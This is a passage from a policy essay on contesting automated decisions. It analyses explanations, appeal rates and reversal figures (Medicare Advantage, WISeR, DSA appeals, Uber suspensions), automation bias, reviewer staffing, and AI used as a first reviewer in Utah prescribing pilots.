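Incomplete and confusing explanations are better documented. Facebook added a button that told users why they were seeing an advertisement, but Andreou and colleagues (cited by Le Merrer and Trédan) found its explanations "incomplete" and potentially misleading. Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although she had been denied a phone contract because of its assessment. Neither case proves an intention to deceive, but an honest mistake could leave a customer just as badly informed.

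Secrecy has also hindered actual challenges, including CK's long court case and hearings in Idaho where people couldn't use the assessment booklet.

Someone who puts explanation first can accept all this and reply that explanations need auditing. Courts kept the duty to give reasons after the census case, and lawmakers can keep it even though some lenders may cheat. Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. A lender that had to fix its method, random seeds and tie-breaking rule before seeing any applicants would have much less room to choose among explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find the kinds of cases in which different methods agree and the choice of method therefore matters less.

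Others would restrict which models can be used. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that post-hoc explanations aren't reliable enough to overturn unfair decisions, and that only models people can interpret should make fully automated decisions. Metikoš hopes the EU's top court will read the newer right to an explanation in the AI Act as requiring interpretable models in high-stakes cases.

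Bordt and colleagues doubt that auditing explanations is worthwhile, because an auditor with enough access to check an explanation can usually test the decisions directly and then no longer needs the explanation. This argument is convincing for discrimination, where Zhou and Joachims' outsiders learned more from the decisions than from the official justifications. But it is less convincing for the loan applicant, because an audit of the bank's decisions could easily miss one false record that she would recognise immediately.

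Even if its model is readable, a bank can still choose which reasons to give. With a very simple formula, it could write to the applicant only about her income. She would see the other reasons only if the bank sent her the whole calculation, including the points it took off for a missed payment.

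## Do people challenge decisions, and do they win?

Metikoš fears that explanations calm people who ought to object, while those who put explanation first expect it to help people object. A few researchers have studied how people react to explanations, mostly by asking for their opinions. Regulators collect figures on appeals against health insurers and social media companies, which provide far more evidence about what people do.

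### Whether explanations lead people to object

Schmude and colleagues describe two studies that seem to disagree. In Yurrita et al. (2023), explanations improved participants' opinion of the information they received, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But explanations alone did not prompt participants to question the decision-making process as a whole. In VanNostrand et al. (2024), counterfactual explanations did lead participants to challenge the system, by revealing inconsistencies in it.

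Both findings could be right. Someone who learns that a bank would have approved her for a larger loan has something obviously odd to complain about, but many explanations don't reveal anything odd.

Fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because people can come to see a wrong decision as fair as easily as a right one. To distinguish the two cases, a study would have to include decisions the researchers know are wrong and record whether participants challenge them more often than the others.

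Interviews better show what people want when they disagree with a decision. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Amsterdam had designed but never deployed a model to estimate whether a home reported to the city was an illegal holiday let. The participants imagined that the model had flagged them, and said what they would contest and what they would need to do so.

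They wanted information that would help them understand the decision and act on it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside advisers, get support from the city and from other people it had flagged, and know who was responsible. People may overestimate how hard they would fight an imaginary accusation, but these answers suggest that a letter of explanation would not have satisfied them. Yurrita and colleagues also warn, citing earlier studies, that a poorly designed way to contest a decision may not make it seem more legitimate or make people feel they had any influence on it.

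### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the insurance. These companies require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate those decisions from others. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to refusals, not of how well AI decides.

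Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (roughly 470,000), up from 7.5% in 2019, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, or roughly 380,000.

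A high reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were poor. KFF points out that it can also mean the first requests lacked documents that doctors later supplied.

Insurers may also give way on appeal to protect their quality ratings. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, the insurer's public quality rating falls, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). An insurer that expects few appeals could therefore deny requests freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals.

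The newest figures fit that account. In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers in two other programmes, where no independent review follows automatically, reversed 47% and 43%. The programmes differ in other ways too, so automatic review may not fully explain the gap. The 67% figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that the rate fell from the year before.

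A new federal rule requires insurers to publish these percentages, but not the number of appeals behind them. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### From 1,000 wrong refusals to 80 corrections

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the process runs as follows:

1. 1,000 people receive a wrong refusal.
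2. 100 of them appeal.
3. 80 of them win.
4. 920 still have a wrong refusal, of whom 900 never appealed.

When 10% of wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct 8% of wrongful refusals (0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08).

Better reviewers alone would correct only a few more mistakes. If they decided every appeal correctly, they would correct 100 mistakes instead of 80. Doubling the number of people who appeal would correct 160 with the same reviewers. To correct half of the mistakes at the present success rate, 62.5% of the people affected would have to appeal. Even people who win their appeals may have waited for treatment they needed.

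*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 250 treatment refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The auditors estimated that 13% of the refusals were wrong, because the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 3% of cases, insurers reversed such a refusal within three months.

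About 130 out of 1,000 refusals were wrong. Insurers corrected about 30 of those within three months, mostly after appeals, and left about 100 in place. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone had appealed. Robodebt's tribunal similarly worked for the people who used it.

### Why a high success rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so an 80% success rate doesn't show that 80% of all refusals are wrong. Two insurers could each refuse 10,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and reverse 80 refusals, giving both a success rate of 80%. The first might have made only 80 mistakes, all of which were appealed, while the second made 5,000 and nearly all of the people affected never appealed.

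Appeals do set limits on the error rate, if one assumes that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Write a for the share of refusals that people appeal and s for the share of appeals that succeed. Then:

- At least a × s of all refusals were wrong, since those are the ones that reviewers reversed.
- At most 1 − a × (1 − s) were wrong, since reviewers confirmed the rest.

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 98%. This range gives almost no information about the error rate, because it depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, which is unknown.

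The 2019 audit sampled refusals at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found an error rate of 13%. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. Treating that reversal rate as the error rate for all refusals would have overestimated errors sixfold.

Together, the two sources also suggest that wrongly refused patients are more likely than others to appeal, though most still don't. Patients appealed about 75 of every 1,000 refusals in 2019, and insurers reversed at least 60 of them. The audit implies that only about 30 of the reversed refusals had been wrong. That would mean about 23% of wrongly refused patients appealed, compared with about 5% of the rest. The other 30 or so reversals presumably went to people who supplied something missing from the first request. These estimates are rough because the audit's 3% rests on a handful of cases and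 some reversals may have come after the three months.

Comparing success rates across different kinds of decision can also mislead. The inspector general looked at 19 insurers' refusals, in June 2024, to cover three kinds of care that patients may need after leaving hospital. The first four columns of figures come from KFF's summary, and the last is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Average Medicare payment per stay | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed on appeal |
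|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals succeeded much more often for nursing care than for hospital care, but they reversed a similar share of all refusals for each of the three types of care. The higher success rate could be because insurers made more mistakes when refusing nursing care, or because nursing patients appealed only the clearest mistakes.

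The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* treats the 95% overturn rate for appealed nursing refusals as grounds for concern about the 82% that nobody appealed. That seems like a good reason to investigate. If the unappealed refusals were as weak as the appealed ones, nearly all of them were wrong, but only checking a random sample could establish whether they were.

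### An AI pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. Doctors there now either request approval in advance for certain treatments, such as electrical nerve stimulators, or have their claims reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

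On paper, people have several protections. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician must review every refusal. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another doctor. Patients and providers can appeal denied claims, and a company earns nothing from a refusal if a claims appeal later succeeds.

But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. Someone therefore has to risk paying for the treatment before an appeal is possible. A patient who can't afford that risk, and whose doctor won't take it, can only ask for the request to be resubmitted.

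The financial penalty for wrong refusals is also weaker than it looks. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves. At the rates in the funnel above, a company that wrongly refused 1,000 requests would lose its payment for the 80 that people successfully appealed, but could keep its payment for the other 920, apart from any that doctors got approved by resubmitting. CMS audits the companies and can expel those that are often wrong, but a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

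Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. The refusals may have been justified, because CMS chose treatments it considers prone to waste and fraud.

Some patients and doctors could not have responded to a refusal because they did not receive a proper decision letter. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent the companies early in 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and complained that Virtix's letters in Washington State were sometimes blank or incomplete. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had dealt with most causes of its backlog. The Arizona company blamed technical problems after a late start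 and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

A blank letter gives the recipient neither notice nor an explanation, and they can hardly prepare a new request from it. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

Outsiders still can't tell how many of WISeR's refusals are appealed or overturned. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for the number of refusals and the appeal rate in each state. Figures from 2022, when traditional Medicare required prior authorisation for only a few services, suggest what to expect. Patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals that year and won 28.7% of those appeals, according to KFF, so appeals reversed fewer than 2 refusals in 100. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December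 2026, and opponents in Congress may use the next spending law to stop the programme.

### Reasons and appeals on social media

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people both explanations of platforms' decisions and ways to contest them. In a written answer to the European Parliament, Commission vice-president Virkkunen (2026) described the safeguards for users whose posts are removed as clear explanations and "robust appeal mechanisms". Users can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body.

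The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in about two years. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, far more than courts could have handled. The announcement doesn't include the number of decisions users didn't appeal, so readers can't tell from the 30% how many mistakes remain.

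The platforms rejected the other 115 million or so appeals, and very few of those went further. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a closer look at one of these bodies. People can submit a dispute free of charge. The centre asks the platform for the post in question and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. From April 2025 to March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average:

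| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after a review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after a review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% or 59% of their cases, depending on whether the count includes cases that nobody examined. Neither figure shows how many users got what they wanted, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and the platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out.

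Default decisions are most common in disputes where people have the most to lose. More than 5,000 people with eligible disputes wanted to recover a suspended account, which for some was a source of income. The centre received enough information from the platforms to review fewer than 150 of those cases, and users won 35% of them. The overall win rate of 59% comes mostly from disputes in which someone had reported a post and the platform had left it up. Users won 63% of those disputes, and 52% of the ones in which a platform had removed their own posts.

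Under the DSA, a user can have an explanation and a right to appeal but still get no remedy. A platform can frustrate an independent review by not responding, so the user wins the ruling but doesn't get her account back.

### Who appeals, and what makes it more likely

The Medicare figures can't show whether poor, sick or less educated patients appeal less than others, because insurers report totals by contract, not by type of patient. But appeal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of those by CVS, so the decision to appeal probably depends on more than the patient's determination.

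People seem to appeal more often when more is at stake. Among three kinds of care after a hospital stay, the appeal rate was 18% for the least expensive and 36% for the most expensive. All three rates were above the 11.5% for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

Appeals may also be more common when a business stands to gain. In traditional Medicare in 2022, the appeal rate was 19.6% for regular ambulance journeys and 1.5% for medical equipment and supplies, although appeals over equipment succeeded more often (63.9% against 26.3%). An ambulance company that drives the same patient several times a week has a steady income to protect, while someone who needs one piece of equipment may have nobody to appeal on her behalf.

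Having to appeal repeatedly wears people down as well. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing-home trade association, who said he had helped residents of his own facilities appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". A resident without that help could win 11 times, miss the deadline for the next appeal and have to leave. Insurers also refused nursing-home residents more often, rejecting 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care compared with 11% of everyone else's, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Many residents are presumably too ill to appeal alone.

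Some people may hesitate to challenge a decision because a complaint can count against them. Maynard's *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports for late 2025, finds that platforms suspend far more people for filing unfounded appeals than for filing unfounded reports about other users. Platforms need some defence against large numbers of baseless complaints, but a user with a good case may not know whether the platform will see it as baseless.

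More people use an appeal system when it covers the disputes they have and when organisations encourage them. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months, it began accepting cases about Instagram and about suspended accounts, which quickly became its largest category. It credits user groups for its busiest month. These groups play a similar role to the doctors who file appeals for their patients, and both examples suggest that people are more likely to challenge a decision if somebody else can do much of the work.

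An explanation can still help the person who does that work. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused to pay for an MRI of an injured hand because the patient had not first had an X-ray. Medicare does not require one, and the insurer reversed its decision on appeal. Only someone who knew Medicare's rules could have spotted the mistake from the insurer's stated reason. A doctor's office might know those rules, but most patients would not.

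In another case, a clinic didn't need much of an explanation to challenge a refusal. An insurer refused to pay for radiation therapy because it could find no prior authorisation on file, so the clinic sent a screenshot of the authorisation. The insurer paid and reported that it had updated its system to correct the error. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes other refusals that insurers reversed without reporting a similar fix.

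### Telling explanation and easy appeal apart

Anyone who wants to know whether an explanation or an easy appeal does more to correct mistakes would have to vary them separately. Researchers could randomly assign people who receive a refusal to one of four groups. Half would get a short notice and half a full explanation. Within each half, some would face the ordinary appeal procedure, and others would get a form that the decision maker had already filled in and an adviser to call. Suppose each group includes 1,000 people whose refusals are wrong, and this many of them appeal (the numbers are invented):

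| | Ordinary appeal | Easy appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 50 | 200 |
| Full explanation | 70 | 320 |

Here the explanation adds 20 appeals when appealing is hard and 120 when it is easy. A study that tested explanations only alongside the ordinary procedure would find little effect. If the explanation reduced appeals instead, Metikoš would be right that explanations act as a sedative.

The researchers would also have to check a random sample of refusals, as the 2019 auditors did, to find out which were wrong. Counting appeals is not enough, because a good explanation might lead people with weak cases to drop them and people with strong cases to go ahead. The number of appeals could then fall while the number of corrections rose.

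Of the studies above, the 2023 study by Yurrita and others comes closest to comparing explanations with ways to contest, since it covered both. But the results that Schmude and colleagues report from it are about how fair the process seemed, not how many wrong decisions participants got reversed. The official figures don't allow the comparison either. The DSA gives every user in the EU a right to both reasons and an appeal, so no group has only one of them, and the Medicare figures don't record how well each refusal was explained.

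A platform that handles millions of complaints could run an experiment without withholding any reasons the law requires. It could compare its usual notice with a fuller one and its usual complaint form with a shorter one, and have independent reviewers check a sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

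## Who reviews the challenge when AI decides at scale

Making appeals easier leads to more corrections only if a competent person reviews them. A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software will uphold most of its mistakes, and a reviewer with three minutes for each case may do little better.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. The crews also cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

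Green and Chen (2019) tested a task closer to an official decision, giving participants case files about defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

The bias persists with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. An appeals office could easily create the same problem by letting staff uphold a refusal with one click but making them write a page to reverse it.

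*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people rely less on wrong advice when the interface forces them to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. But users liked these interfaces less than easier ones, so a busy office may be tempted to switch them off.

Accurate systems are especially hard to supervise. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct ones. She fixes 50 mistakes but makes 198 new ones.

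Appeals improve the reviewer's odds because people with good cases are more likely to come forward. If 40 of the 100 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 40 people whose decisions were right, the same reviewer fixes 20 mistakes and makes about one new one. She may do better still, because the people who appeal can tell her things that aren't in the file. But 80 mistakes remain, including 60 she never sees because nobody appealed them.

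### Green's case against relying on a human check

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, criticises laws that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these laws require, so the laws do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. When such a system goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

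Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the system was introduced.

His argument is strongest against an official who approves a stream of recommendations and weaker against a reviewer who hears from the affected person, for the reasons in the example. It still applies to that reviewer if she starts from the system's answer and looks for reasons to keep it, as Citron feared hearing officers would. An agency could test for this by slipping cases with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches.

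### Uber's automatic suspensions

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare, or when their customer ratings were too low. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

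In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports two violations. Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. The Board puts the number of French drivers at 171. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first violation to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these suspensions and in some permanent removals for low ratings.

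Uber disputes this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a spokesperson told Sterling that Uber's policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension. Uber also said fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

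Even if drivers could dispute a suspension, as Uber says, a later review may not help them much. Suppose a driver earns €150 a day and the software suspends her for three days. She may have her account back before anyone reads her complaint, leaving the reviewer nothing to reverse. A right to have the suspension reconsidered doesn't get her the €450 she lost. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

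Uber could probably have afforded such a check for at least some decisions. By its own figure, there were 126 removals, so one employee spending an hour on each would have finished in just over three weeks. There may have been far more fraud suspensions, and a company has good reason to stop suspected fraud quickly. It could still have a person review each case within hours and pay the driver for lost time if the suspicion was wrong.

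The fine doesn't compensate the drivers either. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The complaint did lead to a change, since the Dutch authority reports that Uber has stopped the violations. But the decision came six years after the drivers complained.

### When no single decision is a refusal

A suspended driver at least knows what happened to her. AI agents, which carry out a task through many steps of their own, can leave a person worse off without ever refusing her anything. A bank's agent might handle the loan applicant's request like this:

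1. It looks up her credit file and attaches another person's missed payment to it.
2. It classes her as a higher risk and asks for two more documents.
3. It sets a deadline of five days because higher-risk applications have low priority.
4. It sends the request to an old address listed in the credit file.
5. It hears nothing and closes the application as abandoned.

The applicant cannot appeal a refusal because the bank never issued one. If she complains that the bank closed her application, a reviewer may find that the agent correctly applied the deadline rule, even though the mistake happened four steps earlier.

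Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps has no errors in about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰). Almost one person in five is then affected by at least one mistake, even though every step would pass an audit that accepted a 2% error rate. Some of those mistakes won't matter, and an agent may catch some itself, but a reviewer who examines only the last step will miss most of the others.

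Existing ideas about oversight don't fit this situation well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the models of human oversight it compares were all designed for a classifier, a system that gives a person one output to accept or reject. It also describes a condition called tracing, which requires people to be able to trace a system's behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it. With the bank's agent, that person might be the employee who set the deadlines or the one who chose the matching software, or there might be no such person.

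In the SCHUFA case, which involved a chain of two steps, the CJEU treated a credit score as a decision because the lender drew strongly on it. That reasoning might extend to the agent's risk class, but it would be harder to apply if each of ten steps had only a modest influence on the next. The applicant would be better protected if she could contest the outcome, including a closed application, and the reviewer had to go back through the whole record.

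### How many reviewers a bank would need

The number of reviewers depends on four things:

reviewers = (refusals per day × appeal rate × minutes per appeal) ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer works per day)

Suppose a bank's AI system makes 50,000 decisions a day and refuses 10,000 people. If 2% of them appeal, the bank has 200 appeals to review each day. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on appeals, the bank needs 17 reviewers. The table compares this number with how many the bank would need if appeals rose tenfold, or if a person had to check every refusal.

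| | Reviews per day | Hours of work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of people appeal | 200 | 100 | 17 |
| 20% of people appeal | 2,000 | 1,000 | 167 |
| A person checks every refusal | 10,000 | 5,000 | 834 |

A bank that keeps its 17 reviewers after the rise has two bad options. It can cut each review to about three minutes, which leaves little time to do more than confirm what the software decided. Or it can keep spending 30 minutes on each appeal and let a queue build up. The reviewers finish 204 appeals a day, so the queue grows by almost 1,800 a day. After 20 working days it holds about 36,000 appeals, and someone who appeals then will wait more than eight months.

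The bank could also refuse fewer people, which is the only solution that saves it money on reviews. A review takes 30 minutes of staff time, so at the old appeal rate of 2%, each borderline refusal added an average of 36 seconds of work. At the new rate, it adds six minutes.

### When AI writes the appeal

A tenfold rise is plausible because AI tools can now draft an appeal in seconds. This could greatly help people who would otherwise never have appealed. A patient could give her refusal letter to a language model and learn that Medicare doesn't require an X-ray before an MRI, which she would previously have had to learn from her doctor's office.

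In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that complaint volumes, driven partly by AI, were straining data protection authorities, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Board asked the European Commission for a law that would let regulators in different fields share information. The warning doesn't show how many of the extra complaints were justified.

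Whether many more appeals help people depends on how they affect the quality of review. Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 refusals are wrong. Before the tools arrive, 100 of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80 win. Afterwards, 600 of them appeal, and so do 1,400 people whom the bank was right to refuse.

- If the bank hires enough reviewers to keep the same standard, 480 people win.
- If it cuts reviews to three minutes and they catch only 20% of mistakes, 120 people win.

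The rushed reviews still correct more mistakes than before, but each wronged person's chance of winning falls from 80% to 20%. People with complicated cases may no longer get a careful hearing. The rushed reviewers may also overturn some correct refusals, which could give people loans they can't repay.

The bank can reduce the work without discouraging appeals. If 300 of the 2,000 appeals concern missed payments that belong to somebody with the same name, the bank could investigate the matching software once instead of spending 150 hours on separate reviews. AI could help find such groups of appeals. A fee would cut the number of appeals, but it would stop poor people with good cases as well as people with bad ones.

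### AI as the first reviewer

A decision maker facing 2,000 appeals a day will probably want AI to read them first. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a challenge as a formal dialogue that software could help to judge. In a loan applicant's case, the bank would start by stating, without giving a reason, that it should refuse her. She denies this, so the bank must give a reason, such as a missed payment. She disputes that too, and the bank points to her credit file. She wins if she then produces a stronger argument that the bank can't answer.

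Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that automating this would require a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence. It would also require a ranking of which evidence outweighs which. They generally treat arguments from the facts the system was given as the strongest, while allowing people to dispute factual errors. The loan applicant's whole case is that one of those facts is false. Unless the rules give a letter from her previous lender more weight than the file she is disputing, her challenge will fail.

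Some evidence on how well AI handles a first review comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic has been testing a system for renewing prescriptions since January 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

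These results are promising for routine work, but about three months into the pilot, the state said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about performance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If a system sorted the bank's 2,000 appeals at the same rates, it would grant 1,440 and leave 560 for human review, which would require 47 reviewers instead of 167. A reviewer would have wanted more information about roughly 130 of the appeals the system granted. Disputed loans are harder than repeat prescriptions, so the real figures could be much worse.

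The system can approve a patient's request or pass it to a person, but it can't refuse one on its own. An AI reviewer for loan appeals could work the same way, reversing refusals itself but leaving any decision to uphold one to a person. Its mistakes would then mostly cost the bank money, and the bank can afford to check for them.

Agreement with physicians also doesn't measure whether a system gives the same answer to the same case. *Usable Is Not Enough* mentions concerns that language models' results can depend on the wording of a prompt and can be hard to reproduce. Suppose an AI reviewer grants a borderline appeal 60% of the time, depending on how the applicant phrases it. An applicant who knows to submit three versions would raise their chance of at least one approval from 60% to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if the results are independent. A decision maker could easily detect this by rerunning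 old appeals many times with small changes in wording.

An AI reviewer also needs to differ from the system it reviews. A second model that misses 10% of the first model's mistakes at random still catches the other 90%. But if the bank runs the same file through the same model, that model may repeat nearly all of its mistakes, like the clerk who feeds the applicant's data into the formula again.

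Human reviewers may hand their work to AI anyway. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a news report by Naddaf that a major AI conference was flooded with peer reviews written entirely by AI. Those reviewers were experts judging work in their own field. Appeals staff with a target of 120 cases a day would have at least as strong a reason to do the same, and the bank would still count each case as reviewed by a human.

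### Checking before anyone complains

Utah's newest experiment doesn't wait for patients to object. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians check its work in three stages, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Who checks | When |
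|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians, independently, for every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician, for every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | One physician, for a 10% sample and every case with an escalation or side effect | Monthly for the sample |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

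Review by default protects people who would never complain, including those who don't know anything is wrong. A patient can't easily tell that an app has prescribed the wrong cream. Early on, the physicians can also stop a mistake before it takes effect, which no appeal can do.

The protection weakens as the pilot grows. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month in the last stage and 1% are unsuitable. The monthly sample will include about 2 of those 20, and the other 18 will be caught only through a side effect, an escalation or a patient's message to a physician. The early stages also can't rule out rare harms. No serious events among 500 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 60 events among 10,000 patients. Acne treatment is low-risk, as the company points out, so the real rate is probably much lower, but the same test would be much less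 reassuring for a heart drug.

The required agreement rate may also be too easy to reach. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may agree with it too readily, and this automation bias would make the system look safer than it is. Having some of them prescribe without seeing the AI's answer would be a better test. Utah requires higher agreement from a company called Legion, which must exceed 98% over its first 250 renewal requests and 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

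The Doctronic pilot has already shown how officials can use human review to defend a system. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is close to what Green warns about, but the physicians were evidently not simply approving everything, since they wanted more information in 9% of the recommended renewals. The harder test comes in the last phase, when physicians will see only a random sample and most renewals that would have prompted such questions will go through. The American College of Physicians objects to that, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

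Review in stage one of the acne pilot covers the prescriptions the AI proposes. A patient who gets no prescription may have to ask for a physician herself, which the app lets her do for free. A lender using the same arrangement would check the loans it grants and wait for complaints about those it refuses.

The bank could reverse that by checking a random 1% of its refusals, whether or not anyone appeals. This would take 100 reviews a day and nine reviewers. If 10% of refusals are wrong, the sample would contain about ten mistakes a day. Within a few weeks the bank would have a good estimate of its error rate, but only if the reviewers also asked applicants to check their files.

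## Designing a system around contest and remedy

A bank can use random checks to find out how often it wrongly refuses people, but an applicant it has wrongly refused still needs a way to get that decision changed. A law Colorado passed in 2026 contains much of what such a procedure needs. It replaced an AI law designed to prevent faults before anyone complained.

### What Colorado replaced

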